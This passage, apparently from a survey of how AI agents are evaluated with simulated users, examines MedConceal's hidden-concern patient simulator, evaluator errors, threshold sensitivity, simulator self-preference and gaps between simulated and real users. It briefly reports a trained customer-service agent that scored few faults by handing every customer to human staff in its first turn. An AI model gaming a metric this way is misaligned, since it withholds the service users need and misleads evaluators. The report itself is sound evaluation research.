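Repeated judgments also give the evaluator more chances to make a lasting mistake. If there were a 2% chance on each turn of wrongly marking a concern as revealed, and the errors were independent, at least one such error would occur in about 15% of 8-turn conversations and 33% of 20-turn ones. Averaging the evidence over several turns reduces the effect of an occasional odd score, but doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as scoring long and gentle turns too highly.

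An evaluator's error during the conversation can also change what the patient says. Suppose the evaluator overrates a reassuring speech and marks the travel problem as revealed. The patient then brings up the ferry, the clinician offers a video appointment, and the transcript shows a good consultation, even though the patient opened up too easily. If the evaluator instead underrates a good question, the patient may give a vague answer, and the clinician may reasonably move on.

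When a post-hoc judge makes a mistake, a researcher can ask somebody else to read the same transcript. But if a scoring error during the conversation made it go the wrong way, the researcher would have to run the conversation again.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested systems that used a judge's feedback to repair their own work. When the judge was not shown the material that the system was supposed to respect, the repairs left the system worse than before on two of three collections of tasks and made no clear difference on the third. A more capable judge did not solve the problem. MedConceal's evaluator is not shown the hidden concern, so showing it the concern might help more than replacing it with a stronger model. This is only an analogy, though, because a simulated patient does not repair the clinician's work.

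### When the state and the words disagree

In MedConceal, the clinician's words change the status, but another model writes the patient's words, so the status may not match what the patient has said. For example, the status could become "revealed" when the patient has replied only, "It's complicated," and the clinician still doesn't know about the ferry. If the following turns score well for specific plans and for dealing with obstacles in general, the concern could then become "addressed" without anyone having mentioned it. A patient might also mention the ferry while the status is still "hidden", and the clinician would get no credit yet for responding to it.

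The discovery task contains possible signs of both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found more concerns in the human clinicians' conversations than the simulator had recorded as revealed, perhaps because some patients mentioned concerns before their status changed. Qwen-3.5-9B's results may show the reverse. In its 8-turn conversations, 74.0% of the concerns it listed were correct. In its longer conversations, the simulator recorded nearly every concern as revealed, but only 10.2% of the concerns Qwen listed were correct. Qwen may have lost track of the long conversations, or some patients may never have clearly said what the simulator had marked as revealed. Having Claude list the concerns in those conversations too would help separate these explanations.

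A patient may also keep objecting after the simulator marks the concern as addressed. Han and colleagues designed a measure for this, the share of later patient turns that express worry, hesitation or a wish to avoid the plan. But their 20-turn runs stop as soon as the status becomes "addressed", so there are no later turns to measure. Doctor-R1's 42.7% success rate comes from these runs, so the patients counted as successes had no chance to object again.

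Liu and colleagues try to make the simulated user's speech reflect changes in its state. When the companion hurts the user's trust, the user may laugh off a subject, play it down or answer coldly. Without some change in speech, nobody could check whether the user had withdrawn.

Even so, Liu and colleagues' script doesn't quite match the simulated user's instructions. In the script, a user who drops from level 3 to level 2 after a lecture can still talk about feelings. Under the instructions, the user should retreat by one layer of depth, which would mean going back to bare facts. Liu and colleagues note that their reported measures follow the script, so the mismatch affects only how the simulated user behaves.

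Another solution is to have one model produce both the state and the speech, as in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, so that the simulated user's reply can follow its rating of the agent more closely. However, if the model misunderstands the agent, the rating and the reply may share the mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Checking the evaluator

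*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends validating a simulated user as a measuring instrument before using its conversations to evaluate an agent. Han and colleagues did part of this validation by having an independent annotator judge 160 single turns from human clinicians' conversations without seeing the evaluator's decisions. Half of the judgments were about reveals, and half were about whether the clinician had addressed the concern. The evaluator had made equal numbers of positive and negative decisions in each half.

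| Judgment | Number | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the concern revealed? | 80 | 86.3% | 0.725 |
| Was it addressed? | 80 | 88.7% | 0.775 |
| Both together | 160 | 87.5% | 0.750 |

This is good agreement, but kappa would probably be lower in ordinary conversations, where most turns reveal nothing, than in this equal mix of positive and negative decisions. The annotator disagreed with 11 of the 80 decisions about reveals. If these disagreements were spread evenly across both kinds of decision, and the evaluator marked 10 of every 100 turns as reveals, the annotator would confirm about nine of those 10 but find about 12 more reveals among the other 90. Kappa would then fall from 0.725 to about 0.49. Han and colleagues warn that their sample does not show how often reveals occur naturally.

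The annotator also read 24 complete conversations, with more reassuring results. The annotator placed the first reveal on the same turn as the simulator in 20 of them, and within one turn in 22. Twelve of the conversations came from the task in which clinicians guide patients to a plan. The annotator and the simulator both marked the concern as addressed in 11 of these, and on the same turn in 10.

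In the twelfth conversation, only one of them thought the concern had been addressed. So the sample contained no conversation that both considered a failure, although most conversations in this task fail. It gives good evidence about when successes happen but very little about whether the simulator misses them.

All of these checks relied on one annotator. The 160 turns came only from human clinicians, who averaged about 30 words per turn when guiding patients to a plan. With the eight-turn limit, GPT-5.2 averaged 51 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 68. A longer turn can offer empathy, an explanation and a detailed plan at once, so the evaluator may be less accurate on the AI systems' turns than on those in the sample.

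Replacing the evaluator provides a different kind of check. Han and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of gpt-5-mini and kept the formulas and thresholds the same. The table shows success with the eight-turn limit:

| Turn evaluator | Doctor-R1 | Qwen-3.5-9B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 15.0% | 3.0% | 12.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.3% | 7.7% | 2.6 points |

Doctor-R1 stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 36 of the 300 cases to eight, which could easily be due to chance. The first row makes Doctor-R1 look five times as successful, but the second gives a developer little reason to choose between the two models. The formulas may have suited gpt-5-mini's scoring better than Claude's, but whatever the cause, the success rate depends on which model judges.

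On the discovery task, Qwen's score for identifying the right types of concern also rose with the new evaluator, from 0.225 to 0.560, where 1 is perfect. The judge that matched clinicians' lists with the hidden concerns stayed the same. The new evaluator could have raised the score by changing what patients said. However, the score rose by a similar amount when Han and colleagues kept gpt-5-mini and changed other settings, so the evaluator may not be the reason.

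### One judge for both sides

The companion study illustrates a further problem, which arises when the same judge measures both a supposed cause and its effect. In that study, the estimated effect of progress through the gates on the depth of disclosure depended heavily on the method of labelling:

| How they measured it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One judge call labelled both the companion and the person | 0.490 |
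| Separate judge calls labelled each side | 0.150 |
| A separate process rated the whole session | 0.018 |

In the version with separate calls, the judge of the companion's replies was not given the list of things the person might disclose, and the judge of the person's disclosures was not given the rules for opening the gates. This change alone reduced the estimated effect by more than two-thirds.

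Researchers call this problem shared method variance, meaning that two measurements are correlated partly because the same instrument produced both. A judge who finds a conversation warm may rate the companion's replies as more understanding and the person's remarks as deeper. The two sets of labels would then rise together even if the companion's understanding had no effect on what the person said.

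Such impressions could easily have influenced the labels. When two language models assigned 3,000 companion turns to the eight classes of behaviour, they chose the same class only 50.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.427. Random labelling errors also weaken correlations, so the true correlation may be stronger than 0.018, but the original estimate of 0.490 is not good evidence that it is.

MedConceal's link between probing and success has this weakness too, because both measurements come from the turn evaluator. As a separate measure, MedConceal reports how many of a clinician's first five turns were open questions. In the eight-turn test, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B had the highest share of open questions in its early turns, 48.9%, but the lowest success rate, 1.3%. Across the human clinicians and the five AI systems, the rank correlation between early open questions and success was only 0.09.

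The finding about probing could still hold, because an open question may be about symptoms rather than worries, and six clinicians is a very small sample. A better test would have a different model label the probing turns in the same transcripts. If probing still predicted success, the result would be much more convincing.

### Separating the simulation from the score

A designer can use one model to guide the simulated user and something else to score the agent. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) does this for agents that write software. After every agent turn, a language model judges whether the agent has met the simulated user's current requests, and the simulator uses the answers to decide what the user raises next. At the end, another judge compares the code changes and the agent's messages with a list of goals, which a language model writes from a recording of the original user's session. If the first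 judge makes a mistake, it can still send the conversation in the wrong direction, but the mistake doesn't automatically determine the agent's score.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the models' role further. One model reads the agent's reply and identifies what it did, fixed rules choose the user's next move, and a model puts that move into words. For scoring, a model extracts evidence from the agent's last response, and code decides whether it passes. In one scenario, a beginner's spreadsheet for tracking stock grows into a system for several shops, and the user asks for a plan to build it within a couple of months. The agent should reject the timetable. The tested model's reply acknowledged how complex the project had become but still provided the plan, so it failed. Critics can separately dispute whether the evidence was there and whether the rule was sensible.

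*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-service agents for a food-delivery company, and it has the strictest separation between the simulated customer, the state of the order and the assessor. The customer has only the information a real customer would have seen, while a program stores the true state of the order and carries out refunds and cancellations. Only the assessor has the criteria for success. It applies them after the run, using the recorded conversation and the log of changes to the order, and it cannot influence the customer, the agent or the order during the run.

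For example, the system may record an order as delivered although the customer never received it. The customer can deny receiving it only after the agent, or something on the screen, has mentioned the delivery. If the agent never looks up the order, this dispute may never arise, and the assessor judges what the agent did. Jiang and colleagues designed these limits to keep the customer from giving away an answer the agent has not found, and to keep the order from moving towards the expected outcome unless the agent acts.

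In their simulation, an agent that writes "I've refunded you" changes nothing unless it also carries out the refund. MedConceal can't adopt this rule completely, because a clinician reassures a patient or explains a treatment with words, and no database entry shows that a patient feels less afraid. *SimuHome* (2025), a benchmark for smart-home agents, similarly uses a program to check whether a device reached the requested setting, but a language model to judge the agent's spoken answers to questions about the home.

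Jiang and colleagues also have a language model inspect the same simulated conversations for faults, and one failed training experiment shows why both checks are useful. The resulting agent handed customers to human staff in its first turn. It did almost nothing else, so the inspection confirmed faults in only 1.88% of its conversations, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model the company wanted to replace. But the agent passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, against 96.8% for GPT-5.4.

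MedConceal could keep its turn evaluator to decide when the patient opens up and add a different judge to decide success. After the conversation, that judge would read the patient's profile and the transcript, and check whether the patient had stated the obstacle and agreed to a plan that dealt with it. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) already combines a simulated user's own reported state with a separate model's judgment. Cases where MedConceal's evaluator and judge disagreed would be the most useful for a clinician to review.

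MedConceal currently has "no separate judge" only in the sense that its designers fixed the rule for success in advance and a program applies it without anyone rereading the conversation. The result still depends on a model's judgment, because the turn evaluator is a judge and also controls when the patient is willing to talk.

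## How far scores move when the thresholds or the simulator change

A MedConceal success rate depends on the turn evaluator, the thresholds, the smoothing and the language model that plays the patient. The designer could reasonably have chosen each of these differently. A researcher can test how much one choice matters by changing only that choice and checking whether the scores, the gaps between agents or the ranking stay the same.

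### Rescoring old conversations and running new ones

The easiest way to test a threshold is to keep the finished conversations and recalculate the state with a different threshold. The words and the evaluator's scores stay the same, so any change in the result comes from the threshold.

Recalculating scores from an existing transcript can mislead when the state has influenced the conversation. Suppose each of a clinician's turns gives the knee patient a reveal probability of 0.28. With a threshold of 0.20, the patient mentions the ferry after turn 3, and the clinician offers a video appointment on turn 4. With a threshold of 0.25, the evidence does not reach the threshold until turn 6. A recalculation would mark the concern as still hidden on turn 4, even though the clinician made the offer on that turn only because the patient had already spoken. In a new conversation with the higher threshold,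 the clinician might ask another question on turn 4 or give up and recommend an orthopaedic evaluation.

MedConceal is a closed loop in which the simulated patient's state affects what the patient says next, so researchers have to rerun the conversations to learn what a new threshold does. They cannot reuse the patient's old lines, because those might not fit the clinician's new questions.

Han and colleagues did both. When they rescored fixed transcripts at a range of reveal thresholds, every clinician's reveal rate fell as the threshold rose, and the human clinicians' rates fell least. Rescoring was the only practical option for the humans, since new conversations would have required bringing them back. It shows how their recorded questions score under a stricter rule, but not how the clinicians would have coped with a more guarded patient.

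Rescoring existing conversations is enough when the state didn't influence them. Liu and colleagues had no theoretical basis for sending a simulated user back to level 1 after a platitude, so they tested this choice on their 999 conversations between an AI companion and real people, whose disclosures the gate had never controlled. Under the original rule, the timing of people's disclosures differed by 19.8 standard deviations from what randomly reordered replies would produce. The difference was 19.7 if a platitude lowered the level by only one, 9.4 if it took two platitudes in a row to have an effect, and 2.8 if platitudes had no effect. The finding about timing therefore doesn't depend on how severe the penalty is, as long as there is one.

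### Looser rules and lower scores

For the closed-loop test, Han and colleagues changed one setting at a time and ran all 300 cases again with Doctor-R1 and Qwen-3.5-9B. The discovery score in the table is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed concern types that are correct) and recall (the share of the patients' concern types that the lists cover):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

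| Setting | Discovery score: Doctor-R1 / Qwen | Successes in 300 cases: Doctor-R1 / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.670 / 0.225 | 45 (15.0%) / 9 (3.0%) |
| Reveal threshold raised from 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.638 / 0.536 | 7 (2.3%) / 5 (1.7%) |
| Reveal smoothing lowered from 0.65 to 0.55 | 0.634 / 0.572 | – |
| Address threshold lowered from 0.30 to 0.25 | – | 22 (7.3%) / 11 (3.7%) |
| Address smoothing lowered from 0.70 to 0.60 | – | 20 (6.7%) / 17 (5.7%) |
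| No adjustment for the category of concern | 0.616 / 0.570 | 4 (1.3%) / 5 (1.7%) |

Doctor-R1 has the better discovery score in every row, and Han and colleagues conclude that this ranking is robust. They accept that the size of the success rates depends on how the state changes. Doctor-R1 also has the higher success rate in four of the five settings, and they discount the one reversal because both rates are close to zero. This is fair, but the same caution applies to two of the four settings where Doctor-R1 leads. Its lead is 36 cases at the reference setting, but only two with the stricter reveal threshold and three with the changed address smoothing.

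A stricter reveal threshold should lower success, because patients speak up later or not at all. In the discovery task, the share of concerns that patients revealed fell from 34.8% to 15.6% with Doctor-R1 and from 43.1% to 25.0% with Qwen under the stricter threshold of 0.25.

The drop after loosening the address threshold is much harder to explain. A lower threshold makes it easier for a concern to count as addressed, so on a fixed transcript it could never turn a success into a failure. Yet Doctor-R1's successes fell from 45 to 22. The closed loop doesn't seem to explain this either. If the patient's replies depend on the concern's status and not on the evidence behind it, the threshold makes no difference until the evidence crosses it, and by then the conversation has succeeded. Lowering the address smoothing gives the latest turn more weight, which should usually speed up success too,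 but Doctor-R1's successes fell to 20.

Something other than the rule probably changed between the runs, but this is an inference because Han and colleagues don't report repeating the reference setting. Random variation is one possible cause, since a language model can word the same turn differently each time and a small early difference can change the rest of the conversation. But the variation would have to be unusually large, because a fall from 45 to 22 is about three standard errors if the conversations are independent. A systematic difference between the reference run and the later ones, such as a changed prompt or model version, may be more likely.

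Qwen's discovery scores also suggest that the reference run was unusual. They are between 0.536 and 0.572 in all three altered settings, although each setting changes something different. The score was also similar when Han and colleagues replaced the turn evaluator. With the stricter reveal threshold, patients told Qwen less than in the reference run, but its score more than doubled.

The explanation seems to lie in the lists Qwen wrote. At the reference setting, its precision was 0.861 and its recall only 0.129, so it listed about 15 concerns for every 100 that patients had (recall divided by precision). A score of 0.536 requires at least 37 per 100, even if every entry is correct. It is hard to see why a more guarded patient would make Qwen's lists more than twice as long. Qwen also behaved strangely in the reference run of the other task, where the evaluator classified 41.7% of its turns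 as reciting the benchmark's own categories, compared with 0.6% in the 20-turn run.

If the reference run's score was unusually high, the reveal threshold matters less than the fall from 15.0% to 2.3% suggests. Doctor-R1 succeeded in about 7% of cases with the looser address settings, so its normal rate in the later runs was probably no higher than that. The stricter reveal threshold would then have cut the success rate by about two-thirds at most. Repeating the reference setting several times would show how much scores vary when nothing has changed, which researchers need to know before they can interpret the other rows.

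### Simulators and their own models

The language model that plays the user is a bigger choice than any threshold, because it affects every line the user says. *EIBench* tested 15 models with two simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the same user profiles and the same anchors for success and failure. Each simulator also appeared among the models tested. The table shows five of the 15:

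| Model tested | Score (rank) with Qwen3-Max as user | Score (rank) with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +23.0 (1st) | +24.0 (1st) | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | +20.6 (3rd) | +14.8 (11th) | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +14.4 (10th) | +23.3 (2nd) | +8.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +8.4 (13th) | +17.6 (8th) | +9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −22.4 (15th) | −23.7 (15th) | −1.3 |

The rankings with Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulated user have a correlation of 0.93 when those two models are left out. But each of the two scored about seven points higher when it was also the simulated user, after adjusting for the 1.3 points that the other 13 models gained on average with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user. That is enough to move a model many places, since less than six points separate third place from ninth with Qwen3-Max as the user.

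MiniMax-M2.5 moved even further, although it did not play the user in either test. Changes this large can therefore have other causes, but they are rare, as none of the remaining 12 models moved by more than 2.5 points. The preference also doesn't seem to extend to other models in the simulator's family, since Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored two points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user than with Qwen3-Max.

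The same model writes the user's lines and updates the user's emotions, so these results can't show where the preference comes from. A model may rate replies in its own style more highly, or two copies of it may have smoother conversations. A designer could separate these explanations by having one model write the user's lines and another update the user's emotions.

Self-preference may also affect the sales calls to merchants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the merchants in Zhang and colleagues' main evaluation and was also the best of the five large models they tested as sales agents. Merchants accepted 50.8% of its offers, compared with 42.3% for the runner-up, GLM-5.1. A single simulator isn't enough to tell how much of that lead comes from better selling.

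A second simulator can also test whether an agent's improvement from training generalizes. *EIBench* trained Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-Max as the user, and the model's score with that simulator rose by 25.3 points to +28.7, higher than any model on the leaderboard. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user, its score rose by only 13.1 points to +18.9, which would put it eighth. The smaller Qwen3-8B kept more of its improvement, gaining 44.8 points with the training simulator and 40.3 with the other. For this model, the difference between simulators was largest when the agent had to comfort someone or build rapport. *EIBench* suggests that these scenes depend more on subjective judgments of warmth than scenes where the agent has to admit a mistake or hold a boundary do.

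### Strict and lenient merchants

Zhang and colleagues had six language models play merchants using the same profiles and instructions, and some were much harder to persuade than others. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the merchants, almost none accepted an offer from the untrained Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. In the main evaluation, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the merchants, the acceptance rates were 20.2% for Qwen3-4B and 26.2% for Qwen3-8B.

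The rules for willingness and concerns did not make the simulators equally strict, perhaps because some models rarely mark a concern as resolved. When nearly every merchant refuses, the acceptance rate is no longer useful for comparing agents, because a weak agent and a slightly better one both score close to zero.

Both agents improved after training when tested with each of the six simulators, which is good evidence that they had not merely learned to score well with one simulator. The size of the improvement is less certain. Acceptance of Qwen3-4B's offers rose by 26.1 percentage points in the main evaluation but by an average of 15.5 across the six simulators. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 22.3 and 13.8.

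Scores that don't use an internal state also depend on the simulator. *Lost in Simulation*, which measures success mainly by the final database, kept GPT-4o as the customer-service agent and changed only the model playing the customer. Three of the customer models gave success rates of about 67–71%, but switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 changed the rate by nearly nine points. A fixed goal state removes disagreement about the result, but some simulated customers can still help the agent more than others. The paper recommends reporting results with several user models.

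### Twelve companions and seven simulators

Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how changing the simulator affects a leaderboard, using *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions in which simulated users have a hidden disclosure gate. Twelve companion systems each talked to the same 100 simulated people in seven environments, each with a different model playing the user. This produced 8,400 conversations of 20 turns. The same judge scored all of them with a rubric, so the experiment shows how the simulator affects a judge's scores, not scores read from the gate.

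The reference environment was the simulator behind the published leaderboard. Liu and colleagues reran it with a new random seed to see how much the ranking changes by chance. Four of the other simulators were models they had trained, in two sizes (35 and 122 billion parameters). For one model of each size, the training data left out which gate controls each disclosure. The last simulator was gpt-5.1, a general-purpose model that received the gate's rules in its prompt.

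To compare two rankings, Liu and colleagues used a rank correlation. For *n* systems without ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the number of places each system moved. With 12 systems, two neighbours swapping places add 2 to Σ*d*² and lower *ρ* by 0.007. The table gives Σ*d*² as calculated from the published correlations:

| Simulator, compared with the reference | Rank correlation | Σ*d*² | Change in scores |
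|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with a new seed | 0.986 | 4 | – |
| 122B, trained with gate information | 0.993 | 2 | +0.032 |
| 122B, trained without it | 0.888 | 32 | +0.062 |
| 35B, trained with gate information | 0.853 | 42 | +0.022 |
| 35B, trained without it | 0.923 | 22 | – |
| gpt-5.1, prompted | 0.972 | 8 | +0.521 |

In the rerun, no system moved more than one place in the ranking. Liu and colleagues then compared the two models of each size. Removing the gate information moved systems by up to three places, but no system's score changed detectably. This can happen when scores are close. For example, if four systems scored 7.03, 7.02, 7.01 and 7.00 (invented numbers), changes too small to detect could put them in any order.

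Prompting gpt-5.1 to simulate the users had almost the opposite effect. No system moved by more than two places in the ranking, but all 12 scored significantly higher, by about 0.52 points. The simulated users also opened up far more, which may be why the judge rated the conversations higher. If a developer tested last year's companion with the reference simulator and this year's with gpt-5.1, the companion would appear to have improved by about half a point even if it hadn't changed.

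Liu and colleagues therefore propose two criteria for accepting a replacement simulator. It should rank the systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95, and cause no detectable change in any system's score. Only the 122B simulator trained with gate information met both. Liu and colleagues chose these criteria after earlier results had come in, so the criteria need to be tested on a new set of simulators. Both criteria also rest on the assumption that the reference simulator is correct, so a simulator might fail them because it is more realistic.

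The experiment supports the criteria better than it supports the claim that the missing gate information changed the ranking. The 35B simulator trained with this information produced a ranking further from the reference than the one trained without it, and moved one system five places from its reference position. In separate tests of the simulators' behaviour, removing the information from the 122B model's training made little difference to how well it withheld disclosures.

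Another explanation is that separately trained simulators give somewhat different rankings even when trained the same way. The rerun does not rule this out, because it used the same trained model and so measured only the randomness of the conversations. To check, Liu and colleagues could train the same simulator twice on the same data and compare the rankings.

### A simulator that never opens up

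Liu and colleagues tested the simulator's gate separately, because rankings and scores can be stable even if the gate doesn't work. One measure is how often the simulated user reveals its deepest vulnerabilities to a companion that lectures and touches sore points. A lower rate is better, because such a companion hasn't earned those disclosures. But a simulator that never reveals anything would get a perfect 0%, even though it couldn't tell a good companion from a bad one.

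Their main measure therefore compares how the same simulated person responds to a good companion and a bad one. In each conversation, the person gets 1 for disclosing feelings or anything deeper and 0 for keeping to facts. The measure is the average difference:

contrast = average of (result with the good companion − result with the bad companion)

A simulator that always opens up has a contrast of 0, because 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that never opens up. A high contrast requires the user's disclosures to depend on the companion's behaviour. In English, the reference simulator had a contrast between 0.59 and 0.68 and revealed deep vulnerabilities to the bad companion in 3–5% of conversations. The untrained model it was based on had a contrast of 0.14 and revealed them in 32%.

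MedConceal could use a similar check, running each case with one clinician who asks well and one who recites the plan to see whether the patient's disclosures depend on the clinician. Repeating the same test would not show this, because a simulated patient who tells nobody anything gives every clinician a success rate of 0% every time.

### Reading a score, a gap and a ranking

An absolute score applies only to the test that produced it. Doctor-R1's 15.0% is its success rate with a given simulated patient, turn evaluator, set of thresholds and eight-turn limit, so it isn't the share of real patients the model would help. It also can't be compared with a score from another version of the simulator. Developers can reduce this problem by testing an unchanged baseline agent with every version. If the baseline gains 0.52 points, they can subtract roughly that amount from the other agents' scores.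 This would not correct for self-preference, which raises only one agent's score.

The gap between two agents is more informative than either score because anything that helps both equally cancels out, but the gap still has to be larger than chance would produce. With 300 independent conversations per agent and success rates near 10%, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about five percentage points. Doctor-R1's 12-point lead over Qwen is well outside that margin, but its leads in the altered settings are all smaller than four points. Doctor-R1 therefore did better in the reference run, but these results don't establish how large its advantage is in general.

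Rankings tend to be the most stable result when the simulator changes, but mainly where agents' scores are far apart. In *EIBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first and the two small Qwen models came last with both simulators. The ranks in between are less reliable, and a model's rank should not count when the same model simulates the user. Even a ranking that holds with every simulator could be wrong for real people if the simulators all misrepresent how people react in the same way.

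## Whether the simulated state matches how real people react

A simulated patient's concern reaches "addressed" when the clinician's turns score well enough under the simulator's rules. This is evidence about real patients only if their worries ease for similar reasons. Suppose the simulated knee patient accepts a video appointment because the clinician's turns scored well for offering a specific plan. A real patient might accept in the same words because the ferry was the only obstacle, or might do so out of politeness and never join the call.

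A simulator can match the length, tone and hesitation of a real person's replies and still make different decisions. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) says a simulator has "decision fidelity" if, after the same conversation so far, simulated users are as likely as real ones to resist, deliberate or commit next. State-defined success depends mostly on decision fidelity, because variables such as willingness and "addressed" represent a change of mind. However, researchers have mostly compared how simulators and real people talk.

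### Talking like a person

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with people who had asked a chatbot for help with coding or writing. They took 5,000 real conversations for each task and had a simulator hold its own conversation with each user's goal. A language model then described how each user made requests, supplied background and responded to the assistant, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.

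Mehri and colleagues compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster, using a measure that is 0 when the two mixes are identical. Two groups of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. The closest one on writing had trained on data that overlapped with the test.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, brought people into τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that checks the final database. They had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, with the same agent that simulated customers talked to. Three separate groups did every task, so the researchers could also measure how closely people match other people. They combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest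 of the 31 simulators:

| Similarity to human customers | Other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given per turn | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to the agent's errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Agent's success rate, by task difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Index (average) | 92.7 | 76.0 |

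Communication style accounts for about 42% of the gap between 92.7 and 76.0, while the agent's success rate accounts for about 4%. The index therefore mostly measures how users communicate, so a simulator could raise its score a good deal by being less polite, without changing when the simulated user is satisfied.

Simulated customers gave complete information early, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else after the agent made a mistake, whereas people would object. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates above what they achieve with people. Simulated customers also rated the agent generously afterwards. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent was exceeded people's by 55% of the rating scale.

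A simulator that closely matches real users in one task won't reliably do so in another. A small trained simulator, humanlm-opinion, was practically tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the closest match to real users in Mehri and colleagues' coding task, but it scored 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index. A developer who wants a realistic simulated patient therefore can't assume that a simulator will work well because it matched programmers.

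### Human customers with assigned goals

*Lost in Simulation* compares how often the same agent succeeds with simulated and human customers. Its designers ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o playing both sides. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers. If *w*ᵢ is the share of human conversations at difficulty level *i*, the calibration error is

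error = Σ *w*ᵢ × |success with people − success with simulated users|

The agent succeeded with American participants 45.2% of the time, close to its simulated average of 50%, which the choice of tasks had fixed. The averages were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time.

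Some of the first difference may come from how the designers chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 15% on a task has a 44% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks probably had true success rates above zero. Chance of this kind can't explain the second difference, because repeating the 60% tasks with the same simulator should on average move their success rate up towards the benchmark's overall rate of about 68%, not down to 39%.

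Zhou and colleagues' version of this measure is less prone to the problem, because they grouped tasks by the average result across all their simulators. They also report that groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. The error was 9.6 points when GPT-4o played the customer, and between 10 and 15 for most of the well-known models. By this measure, the best simulators stand in for a group of people nearly as well as another group would.

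A simulator can also match some groups of people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people in this age group spoke AAVE. The calibration error was 11.7 points for SAE and 20.3 for AAVE. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A simulated patient who matches the average patient could likewise poorly predict how an agent will do with some groups.

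Chen objects that in both studies the experimenters told the participants what to want. Someone paid to return a lamp will not decide halfway through that the lamp isn't worth the trouble. The studies therefore cannot show whether a simulated user loses interest when a real one would, which is the kind of change a willingness score is meant to track. They can still show whether simulated customers explain themselves as people do, and whether the agent then changes the right records.

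### Parents who say they are busy

Chen had data from a Chinese matchmaking service that uses a language model to sell its services to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. In 793 of 2,790 conversations with real parents, the parent made a verified payment. Chen cut these 793 conversations off at the moment of payment so that nothing said afterwards could reveal the outcome.

The main experiment used 374 conversations, 193 with eventual buyers and 181 with non-buyers. Chen stopped each one at about 30%, 60% and 90% of the parent's turns and gave the simulator the real conversation up to that point. The simulator also had a profile with details such as the child's age and the parent's location. It wrote the parent's next message, and a language model classified both this message and the real one on the same scale:

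resisting = 0, exploring = 1, engaging = 2, considering = 3, deciding = 4

The bias at each point is the simulated parent's level minus the real parent's. Averaged over conversations, it was +0.40 for non-buyers and +0.09 for buyers, so the simulator made parents seem keener than they were, mainly those who never bought. The percentages show where the difference came from:

| | Real parents | Simulated parents |
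|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers: considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers: deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers: resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers: considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Simulated non-buyers showed about half the resistance of real ones and nearly twice the deliberation, but they were no closer to paying. For example, the simulated parent asked "How much?" where the real one wrote "Busy", and wanted to hear more where the real one wrote "No need".

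The simulated buyers' average level was almost exactly right, as Chen says, but they deliberated more than real buyers by 13 percentage points. Differences at other levels offset this in the average. So both simulated buyers and simulated non-buyers deliberated too much. The clearest difference between the two groups' errors is that simulated non-buyers often lacked the resistance that real non-buyers showed.

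How closely simulated parents matched real ones depended heavily on the sales agent's last move. After a pitch, 75.2% of simulated parents were considering the offer, compared with 45.3% of real ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 4.7% and 3.5%. When the agent pushed to close the sale, 10.7% of simulated parents resisted, compared with 18.9% of real ones. Scoring an agent by a simulated parent's willingness would therefore make pressure look more effective than it is, which also matters to anyone training an agent on such a simulator.

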